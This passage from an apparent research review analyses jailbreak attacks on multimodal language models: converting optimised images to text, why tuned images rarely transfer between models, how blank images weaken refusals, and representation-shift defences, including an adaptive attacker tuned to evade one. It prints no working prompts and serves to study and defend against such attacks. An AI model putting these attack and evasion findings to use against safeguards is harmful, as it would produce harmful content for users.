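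Ji and colleagues also made texts with InternVL2.0 and tested them on language models not used to make them. The success rates were 77% for both Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, 71% for DeepSeek-R1, 49% for Grok-3 and 20% for DouBao 1.5. The researchers suggest that the last two, both commercial models, have stronger defences.

These results are hard to explain by similarity to the image's vectors. Each of these models has its own table of token embeddings, so a token chosen because its vector in InternLM2.5 resembles part of an image has a different vector in Mistral, without that resemblance. If the text does jailbreak Mistral, it must be because of something about the words that different models learn to treat alike. But some of these models may have answered many of the requests anyway. The comparison doesn't include the rates for the same requests with nothing added, which would help separate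 these explanations.

### Does the vision module keep vectors close to words?

An attacker with access to the language model could skip the image, tune a soft prompt directly and convert that to text. As the previous section explained, the best soft prompt is always at least as effective as the best image, because it can use any vectors. Even so, Ji and colleagues got far better texts from images than from soft prompts.

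They argue that a soft prompt stops working when converted to tokens because its vectors are unconstrained, so optimisation moves them far from any that words produce. An image's vectors have to pass through the vision encoder and the projector, which are supposed to keep them closer to those of text.

This is consistent with the earlier inequality. Let L(s) again be the quantity the attacker wants to make small, and let R(s) be the result of rounding every vector in s to a token. The inequality means that soft prompts can reach a lower L(s) than images can. But someone who wants text needs a low L(R(s)), which the inequality doesn't cover. A constrained search may end with an s for which L is slightly higher but increases much less after rounding.

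To support their explanation, Ji and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector before conversion and the embedding of the token that replaced it. The average was 0.63 for images and 0.17 for soft prompts, so the image vectors were much closer to words. At these averages, the token's direction accounts for about 40% of an image vector's squared length and 3% of a soft-prompt vector's, so conversion still loses more than half of a typical image vector by this measure.

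The figure of 0.63 is hard to reconcile with the much lower similarities that the first section reported for LLaVA-style models. Those studies used different multimodal models and ordinary pictures, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Krojer and colleagues showed that the backbone can greatly affect which tokens lie nearby. The pictures could matter because Ji and colleagues' method begins by pulling the picture towards a piece of text. If so, the attack would be causing the closeness, and the vision module wouldn't be keeping vectors close to words in general.

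Taking the same measurement on ordinary photographs in the same models would show which explanation is right. A similarity of about 0.6 for a photograph of a dog would mean that the projector places most pictures close to words. If the similarity were about 0.1, the starting picture or the optimisation would explain why the jailbreaking embedding is close to words.

Factors other than closeness also seem to matter. The converted soft prompts jailbroke InternLM2.5 on 53% of requests, slightly more than GCG's 50%, even though soft prompts had low average similarity. In the 2024 experiment, the closest tokens worked no better than random draws from the lists.

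### Comparisons that would test the link

Niu and colleagues' main experiments don't include a comparison with an ordinary image, such as a photograph of a beach. The photograph could be converted to text in the same way, and 20 texts drawn from the resulting lists could be tried on Llama 2. If these texts rarely worked, the jailbreaks would be due to the optimised image. If they worked nearly as often as the texts from an optimised image, token strings near image vectors would tend to confuse the model whatever the image shows, and the jailbreak wouldn't really have passed from image to text. Niu and colleagues also don't try 20 random strings or give GCG as many texts as their own method.

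I expect the optimised image to do much better than the photograph, because the failures of GBDA and PEZ suggest that strange text alone has little effect on Llama 2. But each of those methods supplied only one string, and with 20 attempts, even a 5% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success on 64% of requests.

It would also help to know which requests the image and the texts fail on. In 2024, the image and the set of 20 texts each succeeded on 93% of new requests. If both failed on the same requests, the texts may reproduce the image's effect, or it may be that no attack works on those requests. A more informative test would be to replace the image's vectors with tokens one position at a time and measure how the success rate falls from 93% towards 30%. A sudden drop would point to a few vectors that tokens can't approximate, while a gradual one would mean that the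 effect is spread over the whole sequence.

The 2026 follow-up isn't an independent replication, because Zhenxing Niu, Xinbo Gao and Gang Hua co-wrote both papers. The models tested are also getting old. Llama 2, the only language model in the 2024 conversion experiment, came out in July 2023, and the newest models in the follow-up date from early 2025.

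## Why jailbreak images rarely work on other models

Published results differ on how often an image tuned on one multimodal model also jailbreaks another. Niu and colleagues reported success rates of up to 59% on models not used to make the image, while Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 models and found almost no transfer.

### What the 59% includes

Niu and colleagues tuned images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, two with Vicuna backbones and one with Llama 2. They then tested the images on four other models with 100 new requests and sorted the successful replies into three types. The first four columns of figures combine the results from two separately made images, and the last column shows the total for a single image. All figures are percentages of requests.

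| Target model | Total | Direct harmful content | Partly about the picture | Repeats or rephrases the request | Total, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 59 | 25 | 15 | 19 | 41 |
| InstructBLIP | 33 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 24 |
| LLaVA | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Only 25 of MiniGPT-v2's 59 points and 6 of InstructBLIP's 33 came from direct harmful content. A stricter judge that counted only such content would therefore have found much less transfer to these two models. The other two models' scores would not have changed, because all their successful replies were direct harmful content.

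The LLaVA result has a different problem, which is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the four models complied without the jailbreak image. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that LLaVA's rate of about 25% is close to what their own models scored with no attack, and that random variation between replies moved those scores by about ten points either way. They also gave LLaVA one of Niu and colleagues' published examples of transfer, a request for a fake news story about a politician, without the image and got almost the same reply.

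Two of their other objections are less convincing. They say Niu and colleagues counted any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, so nonsense would pass, but Niu and colleagues' paper lists irrelevant replies as failures. They also suspect that starting from a picture of something harmful, such as a grenade, inflated the success rates, but Niu and colleagues describe starting from a plain grey image when they were free to choose the image, as they were here.

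The remaining result is the 59% on mPLUG-Owl2, which is not one of the 30 models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked. The images may really transfer to mPLUG-Owl2, or the model may seldom refuse requests anyway. Running the same requests with an ordinary photograph would show which explanation is right.

### Thirty attacked models

Schaeffer and colleagues worked mainly with Prismatic, a family of open multimodal models that share a training recipe but combine different encoders and backbones. They built 18 more by pairing six language models with three vision encoders, and the published version of their study also lists DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL Chat among the attacked models. They tuned an image on one model at a time and tried it on the others. For each model, they compared the scores with the tuned image and the original image, a baseline the earlier study lacked.

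The images did not transfer to any other model. It made no difference whether the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, whether the backbone had safety training, or which of three collections of harmful requests the researchers used for tuning.

Attacking several models at once often makes an attack more general, so Schaeffer and colleagues also tuned images on groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Tuning on eight models took about as many steps as tuning on one, which suggests that it didn't depend on a weakness the models shared. They suspect the reason is that a picture can vary in many more ways than a short text. One picture may therefore contain a separate attack for each model. If so, adding a few more models to the group won't make the picture work on models outside it.

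### Transfer between close relatives

To find out when jailbreak images would transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nearly identical models. They all started with the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone and random projector weights, and differed in one detail of their later training.

Some of the variants had extra training data. An image tuned on the original model raised their scores from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. Other variants had trained for longer on the same data. The image gradually lost its effect on these as they trained further beyond the version under attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was not far above its level with no attack.

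The jailbreak image had no effect on one variant of the attacked model, even though both models started from identical weights. The variant's developers first trained the projector alone, with the backbone frozen, and then trained both together, as in the original LLaVA. In the attacked model, the projector and backbone were trained together from the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tuned images on eight of these related models and tried them on the ninth. The scores were close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model, where the images still failed. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open multimodal model and keeps the result private may therefore be vulnerable, because an attacker could make similar variants of the open model and tune an image on those.

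The two-stage result is a clue to the cause, because training the projector alone first just changes its starting point for the joint training. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image features enter the backbone strongly affects transfer. However, they had no precise definition of "highly similar", and they stress that they have not ruled out transferable images.

### Two networks that compute the same function

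*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. Its central hypothesis is that an attack on a model's input can transfer to other models, while an attack on its internal representation usually can't, because different models represent the same thing in different coordinates. Two of the researchers, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the earlier study.

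Their mathematical example has two networks. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), called its representation, and combines them with a list of weights w to get an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network represents everything differently. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is some invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The differences cancel, so the output is the same for every input:

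(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + d. Both outputs become w · φ(x + d), so the attack transfers perfectly. Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector δ to the representation. The first output changes by w · δ, but the second changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two changes are equal for every possible δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ. For one particular δ, they are equal if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, but an attacker who doesn't know Q can't deliberately choose a δ that satisfies this.

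An attack on one network can fail on another that stores the same numbers in a different order. For example, suppose the first network represents an input as (2, 1) and uses the weights (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. The second network represents the same input as (1, 2) and uses the weights (0, 1), so its output is also 2. An attack that adds (3, 0) to the representation raises the first network's output to 5. The same attack changes the second network's representation to (4, 2), but the output is still 2 because the number that changed has a weight of 0.

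Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens when Q is a random rotation or reflection. The attacker picks the δ of a given size that most affects the first network, which is the one pointing along w. Let R be the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first. R is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is

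E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this average is about 1.2%. Strong transfer is very unlikely. The chance that R reaches even 10% in either direction is below three in a billion, according to their bound.

An attacker might try to compensate by making δ about 80 times larger. In this linear example, that would restore the effect's original average size, but the effect would be in the wrong direction half the time. The calculation therefore rules out transfer only for changes of limited size. Real networks are not linear and may respond to a very large change in some unrelated way.

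### Changing pixels and changing layers in image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues first tried the idea on ten small image classifiers that had the same design and about 95% accuracy, and differed only in the random seed used in training. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier mistake pictures of one class for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they weren't made for. Changes applied partway through the network mostly failed on other classifiers, with some success at the earliest layer tried. Larger changes had a stronger effect on the classifier under attack but did not transfer better.

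This fits the derivation, but the derivation is hard to apply to jailbreak images. An attacker who uploads a picture is changing pixels, which are an input. Taken literally, the derivation therefore implies that jailbreak images should transfer to other models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a multimodal model, while an image acts more like a direct change to the backbone's activations, which they compare to a brain implant. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their paper, describes the contrast in terms of design, with text entering every model through a shared tokenizer and images passing through projectors that differ between models.

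The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the derivation, which assumes that the two networks agree on every input. Two multimodal models may give similar answers about ordinary photographs but respond very differently to a picture of tuned noise, a kind of image neither was trained on. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether such pictures transfer between models.

### Soft prompts on other language models

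A soft prompt is a cleaner test of the hypothesis, because its vectors go straight into the language model without an encoder or projector. Gupta and colleagues sorted eight language models into three groups, with the same vector length within each group. They tuned a jailbreaking soft prompt on one model and inserted it unchanged into the others in its group. They did this five times for each model, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the replies. Most of the prompts did not increase harmful output on the other models.

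The tuning was unstable, and some prompts barely worked on the model they were made for, so their failure on other models is weak evidence that prompts don't transfer. But prompts that worked well on their own model also failed on the others.

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved it at several points, which gave them 13 such models. Many prompts tuned on one of these worked as well on the others.

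They compared the models' internal vectors for the same 100 passages of text. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 relatives and below 0.05 for language models trained by different companies. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two groups less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the relatives but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the unrelated models.

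CKA compares how the 100 vectors are arranged relative to one another, so rotating them all together leaves it unchanged, while cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions. A pair of models with high CKA and a cosine near zero is therefore close to the case in the derivation, where both models have the same arrangement in different coordinates. But the formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits a step that CKA normally requires, subtracting the average vector first, and this can make unrelated models look more alike than they are.

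### Text and image vectors in multimodal models

Gupta and colleagues first tested whether text jailbreaks transfer between multimodal models. They used GCG to tune a string on two Prismatic models at a time, then tried it on 14 others. The same string could work as well on some of these as on the two it was tuned on, with success rates of up to 100%, and never work on others. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same language backbone, and the choice of vision encoder made little or no difference.

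The researchers gave these models no image, so the vision encoder could hardly have mattered. They were in effect testing 16 fine-tuned language models, and some of the transfer was between models that shared a backbone. The contrast with images is still striking, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even when the backbone was the same.

To find where jailbreak images lose their effect, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 ordinary pictures through several models and compared the vectors at different stages. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, the vectors had become very similar in models with the same backbone.

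The researchers then took an image's vectors as they left the projector and tuned them directly against the language model. These attacks did transfer. Gupta and colleagues present this as evidence that image jailbreaks transfer when models' representations are well enough aligned just after the projector.

That wording makes the result sound broader than it is. The attack that transferred was a list of vectors, and nobody had found a picture that would produce it. It was closer to a soft prompt that began as an image. An attacker who can only upload pictures would still need one that makes the second model's encoder and projector produce the right vectors, and the experiment left both out. The experiment does help locate the obstacle, because the attacks began to transfer once they no longer had to pass through the projector.

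### One frozen backbone behind two projectors

As explained in the first section, a jailbreaking image embedding must still work when someone feeds it directly to the same frozen backbone. In the derivation, Q is the identity matrix in this case, so wᵀQ = wᵀ holds automatically.

This is consistent with the finding that images fail to transfer between models with the same backbone. The second model's own encoder and projector turn an uploaded picture into vectors, so the person uploading it doesn't control those vectors, and the jailbreak may be lost before it reaches the backbone.

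Using the same encoder in both models removes only part of the difference between them. Two projectors trained from different starting weights can produce different vectors for the same photograph and still let their models describe it well, because a backbone can recognise a dog from many different vectors, much as it can from many different sentences. The projectors' outputs may differ even more for a tuned picture, because projectors are trained on real photographs and the picture may rely on combinations of features that those seldom contain.

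Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the projector, because Prismatic models train the backbone along with it. Two models that start from the same Vicuna end up with slightly different versions of it. Niu and colleagues came closer to isolating the projector when they tested images made for MiniGPT-4 on InstructBLIP. Both models keep their backbones frozen, two of the three MiniGPT-4 versions use Vicuna as InstructBLIP does, and Schaeffer and colleagues list the same vision encoder for both. The models differ mainly in the module that connects the encoder to the backbone. InstructBLIP still produced direct harmful content for only 6% of requests, the lowest rate of the four targets.

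This comparison is also confounded, because the Vicuna versions may differ and InstructBLIP tends to answer any picture with a short description. A better experiment would train two projectors from different random weights for the same frozen backbone and the same encoder, then try each model's jailbreak images on the other. If the images failed, the difference between the projectors would be the only possible cause.

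### Why the converted text might carry over

Converting an image to text removes the dependence on one model's projector. Suppose one model's projector produces a vector close to the embedding of the word "harbour". Adding that vector to an unrelated model's input would probably achieve nothing, because the second model uses different coordinates. Typing "harbour" works in both models because each looks up its own vector for the word. In the notation of the derivation, x is the written string and φ includes the lookup, so Q cancels.

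Language models such as Llama 2 and Qwen3 have tokenizers with different vocabularies and may divide a string differently. But they receive the same string and have trained on a lot of similar text, which could explain why Ji and colleagues' converted texts also worked on other language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues' point about freedom leads to the same prediction. A few dozen tokens leave much less room than a picture for a solution that works on only one model, and rounding to tokens removes fine numerical detail that may matter to only one model. We therefore can't tell from the success of converted text which explanation is right.

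Soft prompts give an attacker at least as much freedom as images do, yet they transferred well among 13 related Llama models, so freedom alone doesn't prevent transfer. It may still matter when models are less alike, because an attack with many possible solutions is unlikely to find one that works on two unrelated models unless something steers it toward one.

Text jailbreaks don't transfer reliably to other models either. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the same GCG string had success rates from 0 to 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), who dispute how widely such strings work.

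### Images that do transfer

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have made images that work on several models, and describe three ways in which those attacks differ from theirs. Some use pictures with recognisable content, such as harmful words that the model can read. Others only make the model's output more toxic in general, without making it carry out requests. A third group aims at one particular output instead of a jailbreak that works for any request. Gupta and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters most.

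Models with very different projectors can still read the same word or recognise the same object, because their developers trained them to. An attack that depends on what a picture shows relies on this shared ability, while tuned noise relies on details of one model that nobody tried to reproduce in another. The failure of tuned noise to transfer is therefore no reason to expect that pictures with harmful content will also fail to transfer.

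Tuned images may not always transfer so poorly. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) claim much better transfer than earlier methods achieved, including to models from other families, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. This is consistent with the derivation, which covers only changes made without regard to the second model's coordinates. An attack could in principle favour features that many encoders and projectors treat alike.

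Gupta and colleagues also suggest that models may become easier to attack in this way as they grow. They cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large networks come to represent the world in similar ways even when they learn from different kinds of data. If models' coordinates converged, attacks on their representations might begin to transfer widely.

More recent papers disagree on whether this is happening. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared language models with image classifiers that had never seen text, using vectors derived from how each model's output responds to small internal changes. A single rotation turned a classifier's vector into one that steered a language model towards the name of the right object. The name's score rose by 3.11 nats, a logarithmic unit, compared with a change of −0.01 in a shuffled control. Gideoni,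 Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that no linear map can fully align vision and language representations, and that the mismatch comes from the data and so won't disappear with scale.

Both papers compare vision with language, but whether a jailbreak image transfers depends on how similar two models' image vectors are. The first result also illustrates why similarity up to a rotation doesn't help an attacker much. The researchers could measure and apply the rotation because they had access to both models, but an attacker with only an image and a closed model can't do either.

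## What becomes of the backbone's refusals when an image is added

An attacker doesn't need a tuned image if the text jailbreaks that work on a language model also work on the multimodal models built from it. Adding an ordinary photograph or even a blank image, without any tuning, is also often enough to make some multimodal models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Text jailbreaks with a picture attached

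In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether multimodal models share the weaknesses of language models. They started with 2,000 harmful requests and turned them into 89,940 jailbreak prompts by using known text attacks on eight language models. The attacks included GCG, templates that people had shared online, and rewordings that disguised the request or argued for it. They ran every prompt on all eight models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They then gave each prompt to ten multimodal models four times, with a blank image, random noise, a photograph, and a generated picture on the prompt's subject. These 20,000 cases, plus 8,000 that put harmful content in the picture, make up the JailBreakV-28K benchmark.

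The text jailbreaks succeeded 56.5% of the time on average across the models, ranging from 29% on the smaller InstructBLIP model to 75% on OmniLMM-12B. The paper's text gives the average as 50.5%, which doesn't match its results for each model.

Luo and colleagues kept only the strongest prompts, so a typical text jailbreak would do worse. But the prompts weren't specialised to the models used to select them. As plain text, they succeeded 66% of the time on four backbones used in the selection and 73% of the time on three that weren't.

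The choice of picture made little difference to average success, which was 54% with a photograph and 57 or 58% with the other three kinds. These averages mostly reflect the templates, which make up the bulk of the 5,000 prompts. The picture mattered more for persuasive rewordings on the smaller InstructBLIP model, where they succeeded 33% of the time with a photograph and 53.5% with random noise.

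Several multimodal models were harder to jailbreak than their backbones. The prompts succeeded 93% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, but about 61% of the time on the LLaVA model built on it and 29% on InstructBLIP. Luo and colleagues never ran the multimodal models without a picture, so we can't tell whether the visual training or the picture itself lowered the success rate. InstructBLIP also tends to give short descriptions, which may explain some of its drop.

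### Plain requests and blank images

A successful text jailbreak has already got past the backbone's refusals, so adding an image changes little. An image has a much larger effect when the request is harmful but makes no attempt to get around a refusal. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect with 1,110 such requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need in order to answer.

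They tried each request in five forms on three models with Vicuna backbones. The table gives the percentage of replies that another language model, Llama 3.1, judged unsafe.

| Model | Text only | Text and caption | Blank image | Noisy photograph | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.9 | 5.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 0.7 | 1.3 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
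| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 5.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 57.1 |

A written caption describing the same scene as the photograph had little effect on the refusals, but a blank image weakened them greatly. The refusals therefore weakened mainly because the input contained image-derived embeddings, not because of the information they carried about the scene.

The researchers also tested 330 existing human-written jailbreak prompts. On the smaller LLaVA model, adding a photograph to these prompts raised the unsafe rate only from 12.7% to 21.5%. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that the picture matters little when the text is already a jailbreak.

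### A shift away from text

To explain the effect, Liu, Shang and colleagues examined the model's hidden states, the vectors that the backbone computes at each layer. For each input, they took the vector at the last position, which the model uses to produce the first word of its answer, and plotted these vectors in the two dimensions where they varied most. Inputs with a picture, even a blank one, clustered separately from text-only inputs.

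Vicuna learned to refuse by training on text. According to the researchers, a picture moves the hidden state away from the region where that training works. This is a distribution shift, meaning the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The clusters alone don't establish this. A picture gives the model new information, so it would move the hidden state even if it had no effect on refusals. Better evidence comes from moving the state back and seeing whether the refusals return.

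Let h(x) be the hidden state for a request x without a picture, h(x, I) the state with picture I, and h(x, B) the state with a meaningless picture B. The corrected state is

h* = h(x, I) + α[h(x) − h(x, B)]

The bracketed term reverses the change that a meaningless picture causes, and α sets how much of that change to reverse. In principle, this removes the general effect of having a picture and keeps the information in the particular picture given.

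With α = 1, the correction reduced the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2% on the smaller LLaVA model, from 31.8% to 0.8% on the larger one, and from 57.1% to 1.5% on ShareGPT4V. The smaller model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%. Setting α to 2 pushed the states too far and damaged the model's answers.

The results for blank images are less informative because, when I is the same picture as B, the formula with α = 1 gives h(x), the state for text alone. The model should then refuse about as often as it does without a picture. The photographs are a better test because the correction has to keep some of the information from the picture.

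Liu, Shang and colleagues also replaced the separate correction for each request with a single average direction. When they calculated this direction from the plain requests and applied it to the jailbreak prompts, the smaller LLaVA model's unsafe rate on those prompts fell from 21.5% to 6.1%. The shift is therefore largely similar across requests.

### The part of the shift that affects refusals

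A picture may change the hidden state in many ways that have nothing to do with safety. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tried to isolate the part that weakens refusals. They collected harmful requests with pictures, some of which the model refused and some of which it answered, and averaged the hidden states for each group. The unit vector d points from the refusal average to the jailbreak average. The size of the harmful part of the shift is then

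s = [h(x, I) − h(x)] · d

The JRS-Rem defence subtracts s × d, the part of the image's shift that lies along d, from the hidden state when s is more than a fifth of the length of the whole shift. It leaves the rest of the image's effect alone. Without an image, there is no shift to remove, so the defence can't stop text-only jailbreaks.

The researchers tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with requests from HADES, which covers subjects such as violence, fraud and self-harm. Each request came with a related picture containing printed keywords. Jailbreaks succeeded 84.9% of the time with no defence, 46.2% when the researchers removed half of the harmful part, and 12.4% when they removed all of it. Removing a component of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. Conversely, adding a push along d to requests that the model had refused turned 68 to 80% of those refusals into jailbreaks,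 while random pushes did so at most 1.6% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that moving the state along d changes whether the model refuses, but weaker evidence about what causes the jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues defined d by comparing refusals with jailbreaks, so pushing a state back towards the refusals should help regardless of what caused the jailbreak.

Two other measurements connect the shift to what the picture shows, not just to the presence of a picture. When the researchers covered pictures of harmful subjects with different amounts of noise, the clearer pictures caused larger shifts along d and more jailbreaks. When they compared five pictures for the same request, the ones that matched the request more closely also caused larger shifts and more jailbreaks.

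### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognises a harmful request but fails to refuse it. In their plots, one dimension separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and another separated refusals from jailbreaks. A simple classifier could also tell harmless requests, refusals and jailbreaks apart almost perfectly in the middle and later layers.

Some of this is unsurprising, because the last hidden state determines the first word of the answer and so has to differ between a reply that begins with an apology and one that begins with instructions. The separation between harmful and harmless requests is more interesting, but the two groups came from different datasets. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's own training data, while many of the harmful ones included pictures of printed words. A classifier could use these differences to separate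 the groups without detecting harm.

The researchers also found that many harmful answers contained safety warnings. They identified these by searching for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in harmless advice. Reading a sample of the answers could show how often the matched phrases were actually warnings about the harm.

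These requests stated the harm openly in text. A model that can recognise harm in a sentence may still miss it in a picture.

### Harm that arrives as a picture

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared refusals of the same content as text and as a picture. They had a model caption 20,531 pictures of subjects such as weapons, blood and alcohol. They then asked three multimodal models to describe the harmful content in either the picture or its caption. They also gave the captions to the original backbones.

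For guns, LLaVA avoided harmful output on 51.9% of captions but only 2.0% of pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat did so on 86.9% of captions and 5.7% of pictures, and the pattern was similar for the other subjects. A low score isn't always a safety failure, since describing a photograph of a knife is often acceptable. The comparison is still useful because the instruction was the same and only the form of the content changed.

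Xu and colleagues looked for the layer where a refusal begins. They converted each layer's hidden state into next-word probabilities and found where words such as "sorry" first gained the most probability. Around those layers, the model attended particularly to the harmful words in a caption, and hiding those words there reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers. The hidden states of a picture and its caption were also not very similar around those layers. The researchers conclude that these layers can't process the harmful content of a picture as they process text.

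To test this, they added the average hidden state of the caption to the hidden states of the picture. Refusals increased, especially at the layers they had identified. But the change also gave the model information from the caption, so it could have refused because it received the harmful content as text, without becoming any better at reading the picture.

A second test avoids some of this problem. The researchers trained a multimodal model to bring the hidden states of pictures closer to those of their captions, without teaching it to refuse harmful pictures. Its success rate on pictures of guns was 30.8%, compared with 2.0% for a LLaVA model with the same backbone and 52.5% for the backbone itself on the captions. The training also used related texts retrieved from a database that included 5,000 harmful ones, so exposure to harmful text may have contributed to the improvement.

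### Where the explanations disagree

LLaVA often fails to refuse an openly harmful request paired with a blank image. The harm is entirely in the text, so the backbone's inability to read harmful pictures can't be the only reason refusals fail. This supports the idea of a general shift. Xu and colleagues' explanation better fits requests in which the picture supplies the harm.

The two corrections also lead to different predictions for harmful pictures. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first holds information about the picture, and the second measures how close the model is to complying. The model complies when the second is above 0.5. A harmful request has the state (0, 0) as text alone, (3, 1) with a blank image, (4, 1) with a harmless photograph and (4, 2) with a picture of the harmful subject.

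Liu, Shang and colleagues' correction subtracts (3, 1), the change caused by the blank image. This moves the harmless photograph to (1, 0), where the model refuses, but the harmful picture to (1, 1), where it still complies. Wei and colleagues' correction sets the second number back to zero, which gives (4, 0) in both cases, so the model refuses and keeps all the information about the picture.

Wei and colleagues' comparison of the two methods on LLaVA-1.5 fits this example. On HADES, where the pictures showed harmful subjects, the earlier correction reduced the attack success rate only from 84.9% to 74.5%, while JRS-Rem reduced it to 12.4%. On MM-SafetyBench, another collection of requests, the rate was 81.4% with no defence, 48.7% with the earlier correction and 11.7% with JRS-Rem.

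However, the groups also got different results on harmless questions. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the earlier correction reduced accuracy on ScienceQA from 64.0% to 45.2%, while Liu, Shang and colleagues had measured a drop of about two points on the same model. Harmful pictures can't explain this difference. The groups probably applied the correction differently, so the retest may make the earlier method look worse than it is.

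The explanations are also hard to tell apart when the text is harmless and the harm comes from the picture. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that models respond safely to such requests much less often than to openly unsafe text. They improved the responses without changing the backbone, by transferring internal signals that arise when the model processes unsafe text. The backbone could therefore respond safely once it had the right signal, which fits the view that the picture fails to produce it.

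JRS-Rem also helps with these requests, but less consistently. On the HADES version, it reduced LLaVA's rate from 67.0% to 35.3%, leaving nearly three times as many successful attacks as when the text was openly harmful. On the larger InternVL-Chat, it reduced the rate from 67.7% to 3.6%. LLaVA may sometimes have failed to recognise the request in the picture, so its hidden state may not have moved far enough along d to trigger the defence.

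A classifier could help show whether the model fails to recognize the harm in an image or recognizes it but doesn't refuse. Researchers could train the classifier on text alone to separate harmful from harmless requests, then apply it to harmful pictures with harmless wording. If it detected harm in cases where the model complied, the model would have recognized the harm but failed to refuse. If it detected none, the harm probably didn't reach the backbone in a form that resembles harmful text.

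### Printed words and tuned pixels

Many of the pictures in these experiments contain readable words, unlike the adversarial images in earlier sections. Luo and colleagues describe *FigStep* (2023), a well-known attack of this kind, in which the attacker puts the beginning of a harmful text in a picture and asks the model to complete the text. The attacker can make the picture without access to the model's weights.

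Xu and colleagues' explanation fits an image of written text, where the harmful meaning is present but in an unfamiliar form. It isn't needed for an adversarial image, because the image's tuned pixels can push the hidden state towards compliance without depicting anything.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded on 5 to 22% of requests, depending on the model, and averaged about 12%. They also tested three other kinds of picture, whose success rates averaged 6.5% for generated pictures of the request's subject, 15% for printed keywords, and 19% for the two combined.

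Luo and colleagues conclude that text attacks are more effective than image attacks, but their comparison is biased towards text because they used the best 5,000 of almost 90,000 text prompts and did not select the image attacks this way. Success rates also depend on the judge and on the text that accompanies the image. Wei and colleagues used the same 2,000 requests and three kinds of image as Luo and colleagues, but kept the text openly harmful and used different judges. They measured success rates of 38 to 50% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 6 to 20% in Luo and colleagues' tests.

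It is less clear whether JRS-Rem protects against tuned pixels. Wei and colleagues tested it on adversarial images from HADES, and the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 76.1% to 11.3%. But these images also contained the harmful pictures and printed words, which succeeded 84.9% of the time without tuned pixels. The tuning doesn't seem to have added anything, so the experiment mostly repeats the earlier test on harmful pictures.

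They also tried an attacker who knew how the defence worked and tuned the image to avoid triggering it. The best version succeeded on 14% of 100 requests, compared with 12% for an image tuned without that knowledge. Another version succeeded on only 6%. An attacker who knows the defence could always use the image tuned without that knowledge and get 12%, so the 6% result suggests that the search for a better image worked poorly. A stronger search might do much better.

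### Damage from visual training

Most of the comparisons so far have changed the input but not the model's weights. But when developers fine-tune a backbone for vision, they may also weaken its refusals of ordinary text. To separate this effect from that of a picture, we need to test the same requests on the original backbone with text alone, then on the multimodal model with text alone, with a blank image, and with an informative picture. Comparing each condition with the one before it measures first the effect of training, then the effect of having an image, and finally the effect of what the image shows.

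Each of these three studies leaves out one condition. The table gives the percentage of cases where the model failed to refuse or gave a harmful answer. The rows use different requests and judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

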